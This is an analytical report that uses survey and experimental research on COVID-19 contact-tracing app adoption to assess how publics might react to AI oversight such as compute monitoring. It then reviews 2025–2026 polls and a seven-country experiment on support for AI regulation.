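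Contact tracing was the most popular purpose in every country. On average, 37 per cent of German, 32 per cent of American and 80 per cent of Chinese participants gave a favourable answer when asked if they would use such an app. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages for a person who starts at their country's average.

| Feature added | Germany (from 37%) | United States (from 32%) | China (from 80%) |
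|---|---|---|---|
| Police receive the data | 30% | 27% | No clear change |
| Private companies receive the data | 31% | 28% | 77% |
| The app can uniquely identify the user | 30% | 29% | 82% |
| Data kept only until the pandemic ends | No clear change | 34% | No clear change |

In Germany and the United States, police access lowered intended adoption of an app by five to seven points, while a time limit raised it by two at most. The matched surveys had suggested that a sunset clause would add about ten points in Taiwan, but a fair comparison between groups gives a much smaller effect, and the American experiment in June found no significant effect. Purpose limitation therefore looks more important to intended adoption than a sunset clause, at least in Germany and the United States. This fits the American warning about function creep and the discomfort some Singaporeans felt when they learned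 that the police could read their data.

Chinese participants were slightly more willing to use an app that identified them than an anonymous one. They already lived with compulsory health codes linked to individuals, so an anonymous app may have seemed less useful. Some may also have hesitated to criticise official practice. Privacy features that increase acceptance in one country may have no effect in another, or may even reduce acceptance slightly.

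Practical faults affected willingness to use an app about as much as some privacy features did. Battery drain lowered willingness by roughly three points in Germany and the United States, and the risk of a malfunction lowered it by about four. In those two countries, 15 to 21 per cent of participants would not use any app, which limits what better design can achieve.

### Appeals to self-interest and the public good

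*One app to trace them all?* (2020) reports an April 2020 experiment in which 518 Germans saw a mock app-store page for an invented contact-tracing app, COV-19 WATCH. The page stressed benefits to the user, to society or to both, and the app offered either high or low privacy and either high or low convenience. The experiment tested all 12 combinations of these features (3 × 2 × 2).

Participants rated their intention to install the app on a seven-point scale. Compared with an appeal to society's benefit alone, an appeal to the user's own benefit lowered the average rating by 0.59 points, and an appeal to both lowered it by 0.42. High privacy raised the average by 0.34 points and high convenience raised it by 0.44. Every version contained some appeal, so the experiment did not test whether an appeal to society works better than no appeal. "Privacy" covered both the sensitivity of the data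 and the user's control over it, so the result does not show which of the two people valued.

The researchers also estimated the effects at different points in the range of intentions. Among those a quarter of the way up, whom they call critics, the appeal to society and high privacy had the largest effects. (Utz and colleagues' summary of the study mistakenly reverses this, saying that critics responded to self-benefit.) Among the undecided, in the middle, convenience had the largest effect. Three-quarters of the way up, nothing had much effect, since those people intended to install the app anyway. Privacy protection may matter more than its average effect suggests, because it works on people who are harder to persuade. However, these finer estimates are uncertain because only about 43 people saw each version.

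The advantage of public-spirited appeals did not last in American research. *Don't get it or don't spread it* (Jordan, Yoeli and Rand, 2021) tested messages encouraging hand-washing, staying at home and other precautions in a series of experiments. In mid-March 2020, with 2,176 participants, a message about protecting the community increased people's intentions to take these precautions more than a message about protecting themselves. By late April, with 3,985 participants, the two messages and a combined version worked about equally well.

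In December, Jordan and colleagues tried the same three approaches on 152,556 newsletter subscribers, to get them to sign up for a contact-tracing app. This time the combined message seemed to do best. The experiment measured real behaviour, but the randomisation was imperfect and the groups may have differed from the start, so the researchers treat the result as only suggestive. No wording had a dependable advantage across the German and American studies, where the combined appeal did worse than the public one at first, then equally well, and then perhaps better.

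### Messages and payments tested on real use

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Germany. Munzert, Selb and colleagues (2021) worked with a polling company for *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*. The company's panel members had agreed to run software that records which apps they use. The researchers explain in *Tracking a tracing app* that people may misreport sensitive behaviour in surveys. The software logged each use to the second for more than a hundred days, and its data went back to the tracing app's launch in June 2020, about six weeks before the first survey.

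In one randomised trial, showing panel members short videos that explained the app or encouraged them to use it had very little effect on uptake. In another, offering people small payments strongly increased uptake.

The privacy calculus helps to interpret this difference. Suppose someone installs a voluntary app if

*b* + *m* > *c* + *e*

where *b* and *c* are the value and the privacy cost as before, *m* is any payment and *e* is the effort of installing the app. A small *m* can change the decision only for people who were already close to the line. If it changes many decisions, many non-users must have been indifferent or slow to act, and few of those who responded can have had a deep objection to the app. The videos tried to raise *b* or lower *c* by persuasion, which apparently achieved less than a modest reward.

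Two features of the study limit how far this applies to other Germans. Panel members had already let a company follow everything they did on their phones, so they were probably less worried about privacy than most people and may have been more responsive to money. A technical failure also prevented the software from recording any app use on iPhones during the original study period. However, *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* reports that two experiments using hypothetical choices, one of them *Strategies to increase downloads of COVID–19 exposure notification apps*, also found that financial incentives could encourage downloads.

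Payments can also produce adoption without support, and someone who installed the app for the money may later switch off Bluetooth or delete it.

### The size of the effects and the limits of hypothetical choices

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives only rough sizes. "Points" means percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Predictor | Effect | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
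| Decentralised storage | 5 points on a 0–100 scale when the text called it safer; about zero under a neutral description | Depends on wording |
| Operator | NHS chosen 10 points more often than the government; no significant differences in the United States | Depends on how much people trust the available bodies |
| Use of data by police or for other purposes | Loss of 5 to 7 points in Germany and the United States | Fairly consistent there, absent in China |
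| Time limit on data | 0 to 2 points | Usually positive, always small |
| Practical benefits and convenience | From about 4 points for hotspot information to much of a 22-point gain with priority testing and the NHS | Consistently positive |
| Name of the app | No significant effect | One experiment |
| Persuasive messages | Small, or dependent on time and place | Inconsistent |
| Payments | Strong effect on real uptake | Few studies, same direction |

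Small effects on adoption can matter more than they seem to, because the share of encounters covered rises with the square of adoption. An increase in adoption from 39 to 44 per cent would raise coverage from about 15 to 19 per cent of encounters, or by more than a quarter. Even so, none of the design features comes close to explaining the gap in adoption between Croatia (2 per cent) and Finland (45 per cent or more).

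The table omits institutional trust because researchers cannot assign it at random. The closest substitute is varying the operator's name, which draws on the trust people already have. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the strong correlations between trust and acceptance found in the surveys.

Respondents also have little reason to doubt promises about an imaginary app. If the description says that only health authorities will see the data, most people answer as though that were true. A real government has to convince them, so experiments probably overstate the effect of legal safeguards. They may understate the harm of a broken promise, since reading in a survey that the police will receive the data is different from learning it after a minister has ruled it out.

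Experiments also make people focus on the information they are given. Zhang and colleagues kept respondents on the article for at least 30 seconds, and Li and colleagues required theirs to pass a quiz. Outside an experiment, most people hear about an app's design from journalists, campaigners and friends, who may describe the same server as a public health tool or as a means of surveillance. An experiment that questions people one at a time also cannot capture organised resistance like the open letter in Germany.

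## How far findings about phone apps apply to AI oversight

Research on contact-tracing apps can help predict reactions to AI oversight only if three things are true:

- People react to monitoring in general much as they reacted to the apps, so the findings are not peculiar to a health emergency.
- The public has a similar role in both cases, which means that the same people supply the data, have to take part and enjoy the benefits.
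- Adoption, which most of the app studies measured or asked about, is a good guide to support and resistance, which matter more for AI.

None of these is entirely true, but how badly each one fails depends on the scheme and on whose reaction is at issue.

### Monitoring citizens and monitoring companies

Tracing apps monitored citizens, whereas compute monitoring and model registers would mostly cover companies. A counter-terrorism experiment gives some idea of how much this difference matters. In *Security vs. civil liberties* (2023), 2,045 Germans read about an imaginary attack and rated their support, on a ten-point scale, for a proposal to monitor calls, letters, emails and social media. Support was 0.57 points lower when the proposal covered every citizen, and 0.66 points higher when it covered only suspects, than when participants were not told whom it would cover.

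People may therefore support monitoring chip owners more readily than being monitored themselves by an app. But chip owners are not suspected terrorists, and some respondents may have cared more about catching criminals than about avoiding monitoring.

Overseeing AI companies could also mean monitoring citizens, because many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies that also serve other customers. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If cloud companies had to report on every customer, they would send the authorities records about many people and businesses with no connection to frontier models. A high reporting threshold would exclude most of these customers.

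The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain which of these records people might object to. Hargittai, Redmiles and colleagues (2020) write in *Americans' willingness to adopt a covid-19 tracking app* that the theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends and receives the information, what it is about, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to let the doctor tell an employer.

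Sending cloud companies' billing records to a regulator would involve no new data, but it would change who receives the data and what it is used for, so an individual customer might reasonably object. But the theory covers only personal information, so it gives ordinary citizens no reason to mind if a regulator learns the size of a company's training run.

### The arithmetic of coverage

If a share *a* of people use a tracing app, it covers about *a*² of encounters. The table gives this estimate for the average of the 21 European apps, for Singapore, and for three countries whose October 2020 adoption appears in *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*.

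| | Adoption | Encounters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, October 2020 | 20% | 4% |
| Average of 21 European apps | 23% | 5% |
| Germany, October 2020 | 24% | 6% |
| United Kingdom, October 2020 | 32% | 10% |
| Singapore, April 2021 (people over six) | 92% | 85% |

A correction for users knowing other users needs one more number, the correlation *r* between two contacts' use of the app. Coverage then becomes

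*a*² + *r* × *a*(1 − *a*)

With 23 per cent adoption and a correlation of 0.2, the app would cover about 9 per cent of encounters instead of 5. Other failures reduce the number of contacts it actually catches. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* multiplies *a*² by the share of risky contacts that the app correctly flags and by the share of users who follow quarantine rules. For England's app the result is

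0.69 × 0.28² × 0.80 ≈ 0.043

So an app used by more than a quarter of the population caught only about 4 per cent of risky contacts.

Compute monitoring does not need mass adoption. Its coverage is the share of chips held by owners who comply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A tracing app would need 84 per cent adoption to cover the same share of encounters, because both people in an encounter must have the app.

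A single refusal also matters far more in compute monitoring than in a phone app. In a country of 50 million people with 23 per cent adoption, one person who deletes the app reduces coverage by about one encounter in 100 million. If one of the five companies refused to comply, coverage would fall by 14 percentage points on average. A government that wants to monitor compute therefore needs enough political support to pass a law, and then needs a few organisations that can afford to fight it to comply.

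High coverage may still be less useful for compute monitoring than for contact tracing. Simulations summarised by Kahnbach and colleagues suggest that a tracing app helps even at 20 or 25 per cent adoption, because each infection it prevents is a benefit. A single dangerous project on chips outside the scheme could make compute monitoring fail. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, have computing capacity equivalent to about 12 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is roughly 27 per cent of deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents. If the five companies still own 71 per cent, everyone else has the equivalent of nearly 13 million. These chips are spread among many owners, but according to *Computing Power and the Governance of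 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), large-scale AI work often needs only thousands of chips.

Cloud companies are most like Apple and Google in the history of tracing apps, not like the apps' users. Masel and colleagues argue that only those two companies could have made phones exchange Bluetooth signals unless the owner opted out, which would have raised adoption enormously. In their view, the companies gained goodwill by doing something about the pandemic, but had little to gain by doing it well and a lot to lose from a privacy scandal. Their argument is partly a complaint by interested parties, since Apple had rejected a change that one of them proposed. But it is plausible that chip owners might also agree to a scheme and then do the minimum.

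### Benefits and urgency

People who installed a tracing app could get a warning or a quick test result. AI oversight would prevent accidents and attacks, which would benefit everyone, including people in other countries, but nobody could identify the particular harm they had escaped. In the privacy calculus, both the benefit *b* and the privacy cost *c* would seem close to zero to most citizens.

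Support for AI oversight could therefore be widespread but weakly held, and depend heavily on who proposes it. In the German terrorism experiment, the choice of proposer affected support about as much as the choice of whom to monitor. Naming the far-right AfD as the proposer lowered support by 0.91 points compared with naming no party, and naming the Greens lowered it by 0.49. More respondents disliked each party than liked it.

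Climate policy may be a better guide than phone apps to public opinion of laws whose benefits are distant and shared. Bergquist, Nilsson and colleagues (2022) combined 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants, to study opinions of climate taxes and laws. Of the 15 factors they examined, perceived fairness and perceived effectiveness mattered most, while knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support. Perceived usefulness was also among the better predictors of app adoption. Because whether people think a measure works matters for two such different policies, it is more likely to matter for AI oversight than a factor that only the app studies identified. Fairness may matter less for AI oversight than for climate taxes, which can cost households money directly.

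The pandemic was an obvious emergency, which limits what the app surveys can show about AI. In *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit*, Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2020) surveyed a total of 3,502 people in Germany, some in July 2019 and others in spring 2020. Acceptance of using personal health data to fight an outbreak rose notably, but acceptance of several other uses of data barely changed. The emergency seems to have made people more tolerant of one purpose, not of data collection in general. There is therefore no reason to expect as much support for AI oversight as for tracing apps, which 75 per cent of people said in spring 2020 that they would install.

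The effects of particular app features may apply to AI oversight better than overall levels of acceptance do. *52 Weeks Later* (Kowalewski, Utz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany and the United States, asking them to rate imaginary COVID-19 apps, and repeated the survey twice over the following year with samples of the same size. Willingness to use most kinds of app fell slightly. How an app handled data tended to matter throughout, while the influence of other factors changed with events.

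It is less clear whether a greater sense of danger would increase support for AI oversight. In the terrorism experiment, telling people that an attack endangered them and their families did not make them feel more threatened or change their support for surveillance, so the experiment could not test the effect of fear.

### Refusal by citizens, companies and governments

Someone who disliked a voluntary tracing app could ignore it. Citizens cannot opt out of compute monitoring, but they can vote against the government that proposes it or campaign against a data centre. A company can lobby against monitoring, move its chips abroad or hide them. But because governments can restrict who gets chips, a company that refused monitoring might lose its supply of new ones. Its compliance would then reveal little about its opinion of monitoring, just as Singaporeans' use of TraceTogether revealed little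 about their opinion of the app when they needed it to enter a shopping mall.

Foreign governments have more freedom to refuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that some AI chips may be in sensitive military facilities and that countries could eventually make their own. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. At that share, a global scheme would lose little coverage if they refused, but it would lose more if China made many more chips itself.

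### Banks and nuclear inspectors as alternative precedents

These differences support the more radical objection that tracing apps are the wrong precedent altogether. Banks must check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and international inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. In both cases, as in compute monitoring, a limited number of organisations give information to an authority and the public has little to do.

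Bank reporting and nuclear inspection probably lack comparable data on public acceptance, since they developed over decades and gave the public nothing to install. This is the usual argument for relying on app studies instead, but a lack of data about a closer precedent does not make a distant one more relevant. Researchers can use the app studies to decide which factors to look for in reactions to AI oversight, but they should not use the percentages as forecasts.

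Banking also shows that rules for companies can affect individuals. Anyone who opens a bank account has to prove who they are, although *Security vs. civil liberties* treats measures against terrorists' finances as placing no burden on ordinary citizens. Identity checks for cloud customers would work much like those at banks.

### Predictions for AI oversight

If people care about privacy design mainly because their own data is at stake, limits on what a compute scheme collects should hardly affect the general public's support. Those limits should matter much more to cloud customers, chip owners and foreign buyers, who could lose trade secrets or reveal their plans to a rival government. The prediction would be wrong if public support fell sharply when a scheme collected more information only about companies.

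Trust will probably affect whom people want to run a scheme more than whether they want one. When Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,254 Americans in April 2020, 37 per cent said they would install a tracing app from a health protection agency, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government, 19 per cent for a technology company and 11 per cent for an international organisation. People were more willing to install an app from the federal government, local government or the medical system if they had more confidence in that institution. Respondents saw all the organisations in one list, which may have exaggerated the differences. The American experiments that described one developer at a time found that the developer's identity had no significant effect.

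By the same logic, people who distrust their government may still want AI oversight but prefer that another body run it. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulating AI alongside low trust in both companies and governments, which fits this prediction. Finding that people who distrust the government mostly oppose oversight by anyone would count against it.

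People will probably fear function creep in AI oversight too, wherever monitoring reaches individual users, such as identity checks on cloud accounts or incident reports that include someone's conversation with a chatbot. Police access made Germans and Americans less willing to use tracing apps, and *Stop the Spread* (2022), a study of vaccination certificates, notes that limits on purpose or use make data sharing more acceptable. Limiting how data can be used should therefore increase support for schemes that hold personal records, but have little effect on support for a list of chip locations. If people objected just as much to police use of that list, their concern would probably be state power in general rather than their own privacy.

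If AI oversight relies on the public to report incidents, there will probably be a gap between intention and behaviour, with many more people approving of a reporting channel than ever filing a report. Kowalewski and colleagues describe a European study of crisis apps in which people seemed interested in volunteering to report incidents, but only 16 per cent had used any such app as of 2015.

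## Surveys and experiments on support for AI oversight

Surveys and experiments on AI regulation are a first check on some of these predictions. They all measured support, and most asked about regulation in general rather than monitoring.

### A seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment that they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI: three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied in three features:

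- the goal (protecting people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening innovation in AI);
- who would develop the regulation (government authorities or technology firms);
- the level at which it would apply (national or international).

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and also rated both from 1 to 7.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (about 56 per cent of the time against 44). They preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international to national regulation, by only about three points each. These effects roughly add up, so people would choose the most popular combination (safety, government, international) about 18 points more often than the least popular one. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint, so respondents mostly supported regulation whatever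 its form.

The preference for safety was about the same for all three topics, but the two smaller preferences varied by topic. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace rules, and they favoured international rules most strongly for warfare. The preference for government authorities was also three to four points larger in the second and third topics a person saw than in the first. If it averaged about three points overall, it was only about one point in the first topic, so people may have formed the preference while answering.

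Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8 per cent of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal about as much as aiming at safety did. This does not bias the other results, because each feature appeared equally often in first and second place, but it suggests that many people chose without much thought. About 39 per cent also failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

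The proposals did not describe what the regulation would require. The government authorities in the proposals would write rules rather than inspect data centres or keep records, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about who people want to run a monitoring scheme.

### Differences between countries

The table shows each country's results beside the share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The trust figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI. The polling company Ipsos gathered them in spring 2025 from 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

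| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred authority | Preferred level | Trust own government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National | No figure |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International | 39% |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference | 31% |
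| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International | 49% |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Technology firms, slightly | International | 48% |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International | 55% |
| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | International | 65% |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about economic growth from AI, and that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private rules because their governments are less equipped to regulate AI. Respondents favoured international rules in every country surveyed except China and the United States, the two leading AI powers. The preference for government authorities was strongest in China, so self-censorship may have contributed to the results there, as it may have in the surveys on tracing apps.

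Among the six countries with figures for both, support for regulation was lowest where trust in government was highest, with a correlation of about −0.9. If people had to trust their government before supporting regulation, the correlation should be positive. Six countries are too few to show that distrust increases support, and including China would weaken the pattern, because support was high there and Chinese respondents usually report high trust. India's low average for support is also uncertain, because more than half of the Indian respondents failed the attention check, and random answers would pull the average towards 4.

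The United States had the lowest trust of the 30 countries, at 31 per cent, compared with an average of 54 per cent and a high of 81 per cent in Singapore. The Pew Research Center asked a different question that spring, and 44 per cent of Americans said they trusted the government to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent did not.

### Perceived risk, knowledge and trust

Before the experiment, respondents said how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how the answers differed between groups, holding country and the other recorded characteristics constant.

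| Comparison | Difference in support (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Sees AI mainly as a risk, compared with mainly as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly, compared with the rest | +0.26 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 |
| High income, compared with low | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.12 (not significant) |
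| High trust in technology firms, compared with low | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Left-wing views, compared with centrist | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Right-wing views, compared with centrist | −0.04 (not significant) |

Trust in government could still have a small effect. The 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, and the upper end is less than half the estimate for perceived risk.

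The questionnaire's format may have exaggerated the importance of perceived risk and knowledge. Respondents rated the risk of AI two questions before they rated the need for regulation, whereas the question about trust in government came near the end, and people tend to give consistent answers to neighbouring questions. Inattentive respondents would also tend to get the factual questions wrong and give middling answers about regulation, which would make knowledge look more influential than it is. People who chose the midpoint on risk supported regulation less than people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, although they should have supported it more if only perceived danger mattered.

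The result for ideology does not extend to every measure of political views. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, instead used voting intentions from a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. They found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. People may follow a party's position on AI even if their economic views do not lead them to it.

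American polls suggest the size of the party gap on AI regulation depends on the question. In June 2026, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. In October, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The October question was about the government's performance under a Republican president, which may have widened the gap.

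### Why trust mattered more for tracing apps

In the five-country survey of spring 2020, people who trusted their government were much more willing to install a tracing app. Trust in government has no clear relationship with support for AI regulation, probably in large part because the questions ask for different things. Installing a government app gives the government information about the user, so distrust is a direct reason to refuse. People can agree that AI requires regulation without giving up anything personal, and they may want regulation because they distrust the companies.

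Different kinds of trust can be associated in opposite ways with support for restricting AI. For *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American survey that asked 1,098 people about trust, perceived risk and support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI. They concluded that people with more trust in government were more supportive of both policies, but only after controlling for trust in AI companies and in AI technology. Without that adjustment, people who trusted government more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28.

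The correlation can be broken down using the estimates from their full model. Each term multiplies a factor's correlation with trust in government by its own estimated effect on support for slowing AI:

- trust in government itself: 1 × 0.08 = 0.08
- trust in AI companies: 0.68 × (−0.10) ≈ −0.07
- trust in AI technology: 0.62 × (−0.18) ≈ −0.11
- perceived risk: (−0.31) × 0.51 ≈ −0.16

The four terms add up to −0.26, and the model's other variables, such as age and sex, account for the rest. Trusting the government made people slightly more willing to have it slow AI down. But people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and to see less danger, all of which made them less willing.

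These estimates use a single question about trust. The main measure combined this question with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and its effect was twice as large, at 0.16. Belief that regulation can work may therefore matter more than trust in the regulators. Both effects are far smaller than that of perceived risk, about 0.5. The American and seven-country surveys disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a small positive relationship with trust after controlling for other attitudes, though only the American result was statistically significant.

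Respondents in the seven-country survey also had no particular regulator to trust or distrust when asked whether AI requires regulation. When they later had to choose between governments and firms, people with more confidence in their government favoured government authorities more strongly. People with more confidence in the United Nations were slightly keener on international rules. These comparisons were exploratory, but they fit the prediction that trust affects who people want to run oversight more than whether they want it.

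*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports that many people want regulation from a government they distrust. In its October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans, 76 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest over data centres. Since these shares add up to 135 per cent, at least 35 per cent must have held both views. On the same issue, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all.

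The importance of perceived risk is closer to the findings on tracing apps. People were more willing to use one if they thought it was useful, and someone who sees little danger in AI has little reason to think oversight is useful. In the privacy calculus, perceived risk from AI increases *b*, the value of the scheme.

### Whom Americans want in charge

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 per cent gave it a 10.

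The question was leading. It described systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability" and asked how important it was that they be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". Few people would call safety or responsibility unimportant, and the question mentioned no cost or objection. It also combined monitoring with oversight, so respondents could not rate them separately. The 78 per cent includes everyone who answered in the upper half of the scale. In the same survey, 72 per cent gave a 6 or higher for the importance of American leadership in AI, and the same share did so for their concern about Chinese leadership. Respondents seem to have rated most things as important, though 48 per cent gave monitoring the top score, compared with 37 per cent for American leadership.

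The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose a named option picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Private firms and the American government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrusted every option. People with no opinion might accept whatever arrangement a government proposes, while people who distrust every institution might resist any arrangement. The question was also about who should run the AI systems, not who should check on the companies that run them. Someone could want a private firm to operate a model and a government agency to inspect it.

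People's choice of who should run the monitoring varied with how important they thought it was. With each extra point on the importance scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 per cent, the odds of choosing the American government rose by about 12 per cent, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9 per cent. People who were more worried about China leading in AI were likelier to choose the American government or private firms, so an international scheme might lose support if politicians presented AI mainly as a race with China.

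Later polls that asked about regulators found a preference for independence. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents could name the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Body | Share naming it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
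| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

International bodies did much worse in this poll than multinational partnerships did in the RAND survey. Respondents may see a partnership as something the United States would join as an equal, and an organisation run by the United Nations as an outside authority. Americans in the seven-country experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules, so neither poll is a reliable guide on its own. Support would also depend on the partner. Across 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

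The public is also suspicious of the regulations that AI companies propose. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, in which 43 per cent said that these proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies and only 9 per cent said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 per cent thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33 per cent were not sure. In the same poll, 89 per cent supported having independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment. If a company proposes independent review, the public may therefore like the idea but doubt the company's motives.

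### How wording changes the level of support

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows most clearly how much support for oversight depends on the question asked. The institute, which campaigns on AI policy, polled 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative |
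|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review process before release (support or oppose) | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
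| Federal national-security testing (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

Respondents favored oversight by at least five to two each time, so the direction of the result does not depend on one slanted question. But support varied by 19 points, and the highest figure came from a comparison that favored oversight. The option with standards was described as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the option without regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity to users. The margin of error was 4.2 points, so most of the differences among the middle rows may be due to chance.

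The alternative offered can reverse a poll result. In one poll, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. The same reversal occurred with a question about banning local data centres.

Leaving out an undecided option also makes support look higher. In the Verasight poll, 89 per cent favoured disclosure of safety tests and the other 11 per cent opposed it. The AI Policy Institute, which recorded undecided answers, found 71 per cent support for mandatory safety testing before release, or about 85 per cent of those with an opinion. The two polls may therefore have found nearly the same level of support, though they asked about different requirements.

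The preference for safety can reverse when innovation is described differently. In another Ipsos survey, carried out with Google and included in the Stanford HAI report, 58 per cent of people worldwide prioritised advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41 per cent prioritised protecting industries through regulation. The seven-country experiment instead presented innovation as an abstract goal and weighed it against people's safety, so someone could consistently choose safety in that experiment and innovation in the Ipsos survey.

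Polls from autumn 2026 found widespread support for AI regulation and concern about the pace of development, though estimates of that concern varied. Navigator Research found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 per cent wanted less. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate poll of voters that month, in which half thought AI was moving too fast.

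In MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but in Navigator's poll, only 33 per cent put a new federal agency among the three bodies they most trusted. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support in the first poll, since 39 per cent of the people in Labow's report trusted neither party to handle AI well. People can also approve of an agency when a pollster suggests it and still prefer independent experts when choosing from a list.

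### Shallow opinions and missing costs

Many people have not thought much about who should oversee AI. In the Verasight poll, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. Asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49 per cent chose the government, 16 per cent chose the companies and 35 per cent were not sure. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states, 41 per cent feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 per cent feared it would go too far and about a third had no view.

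Shallow opinions can still be correct and meaningful. Different pollsters, using different questions and samples, have found majorities for more regulation, both among people who use AI every day and among those who never do. But people who have thought little about a subject are easier to influence when a specific proposal appears, and early support can fade, as Germans' support for government access to medical records did during 2020.

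AI is also becoming more important to voters. The share of Americans who placed it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, according to Navigator Research. By comparison, 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician who ignored majority support for AI regulation would therefore probably lose fewer votes than the size of that majority suggests.

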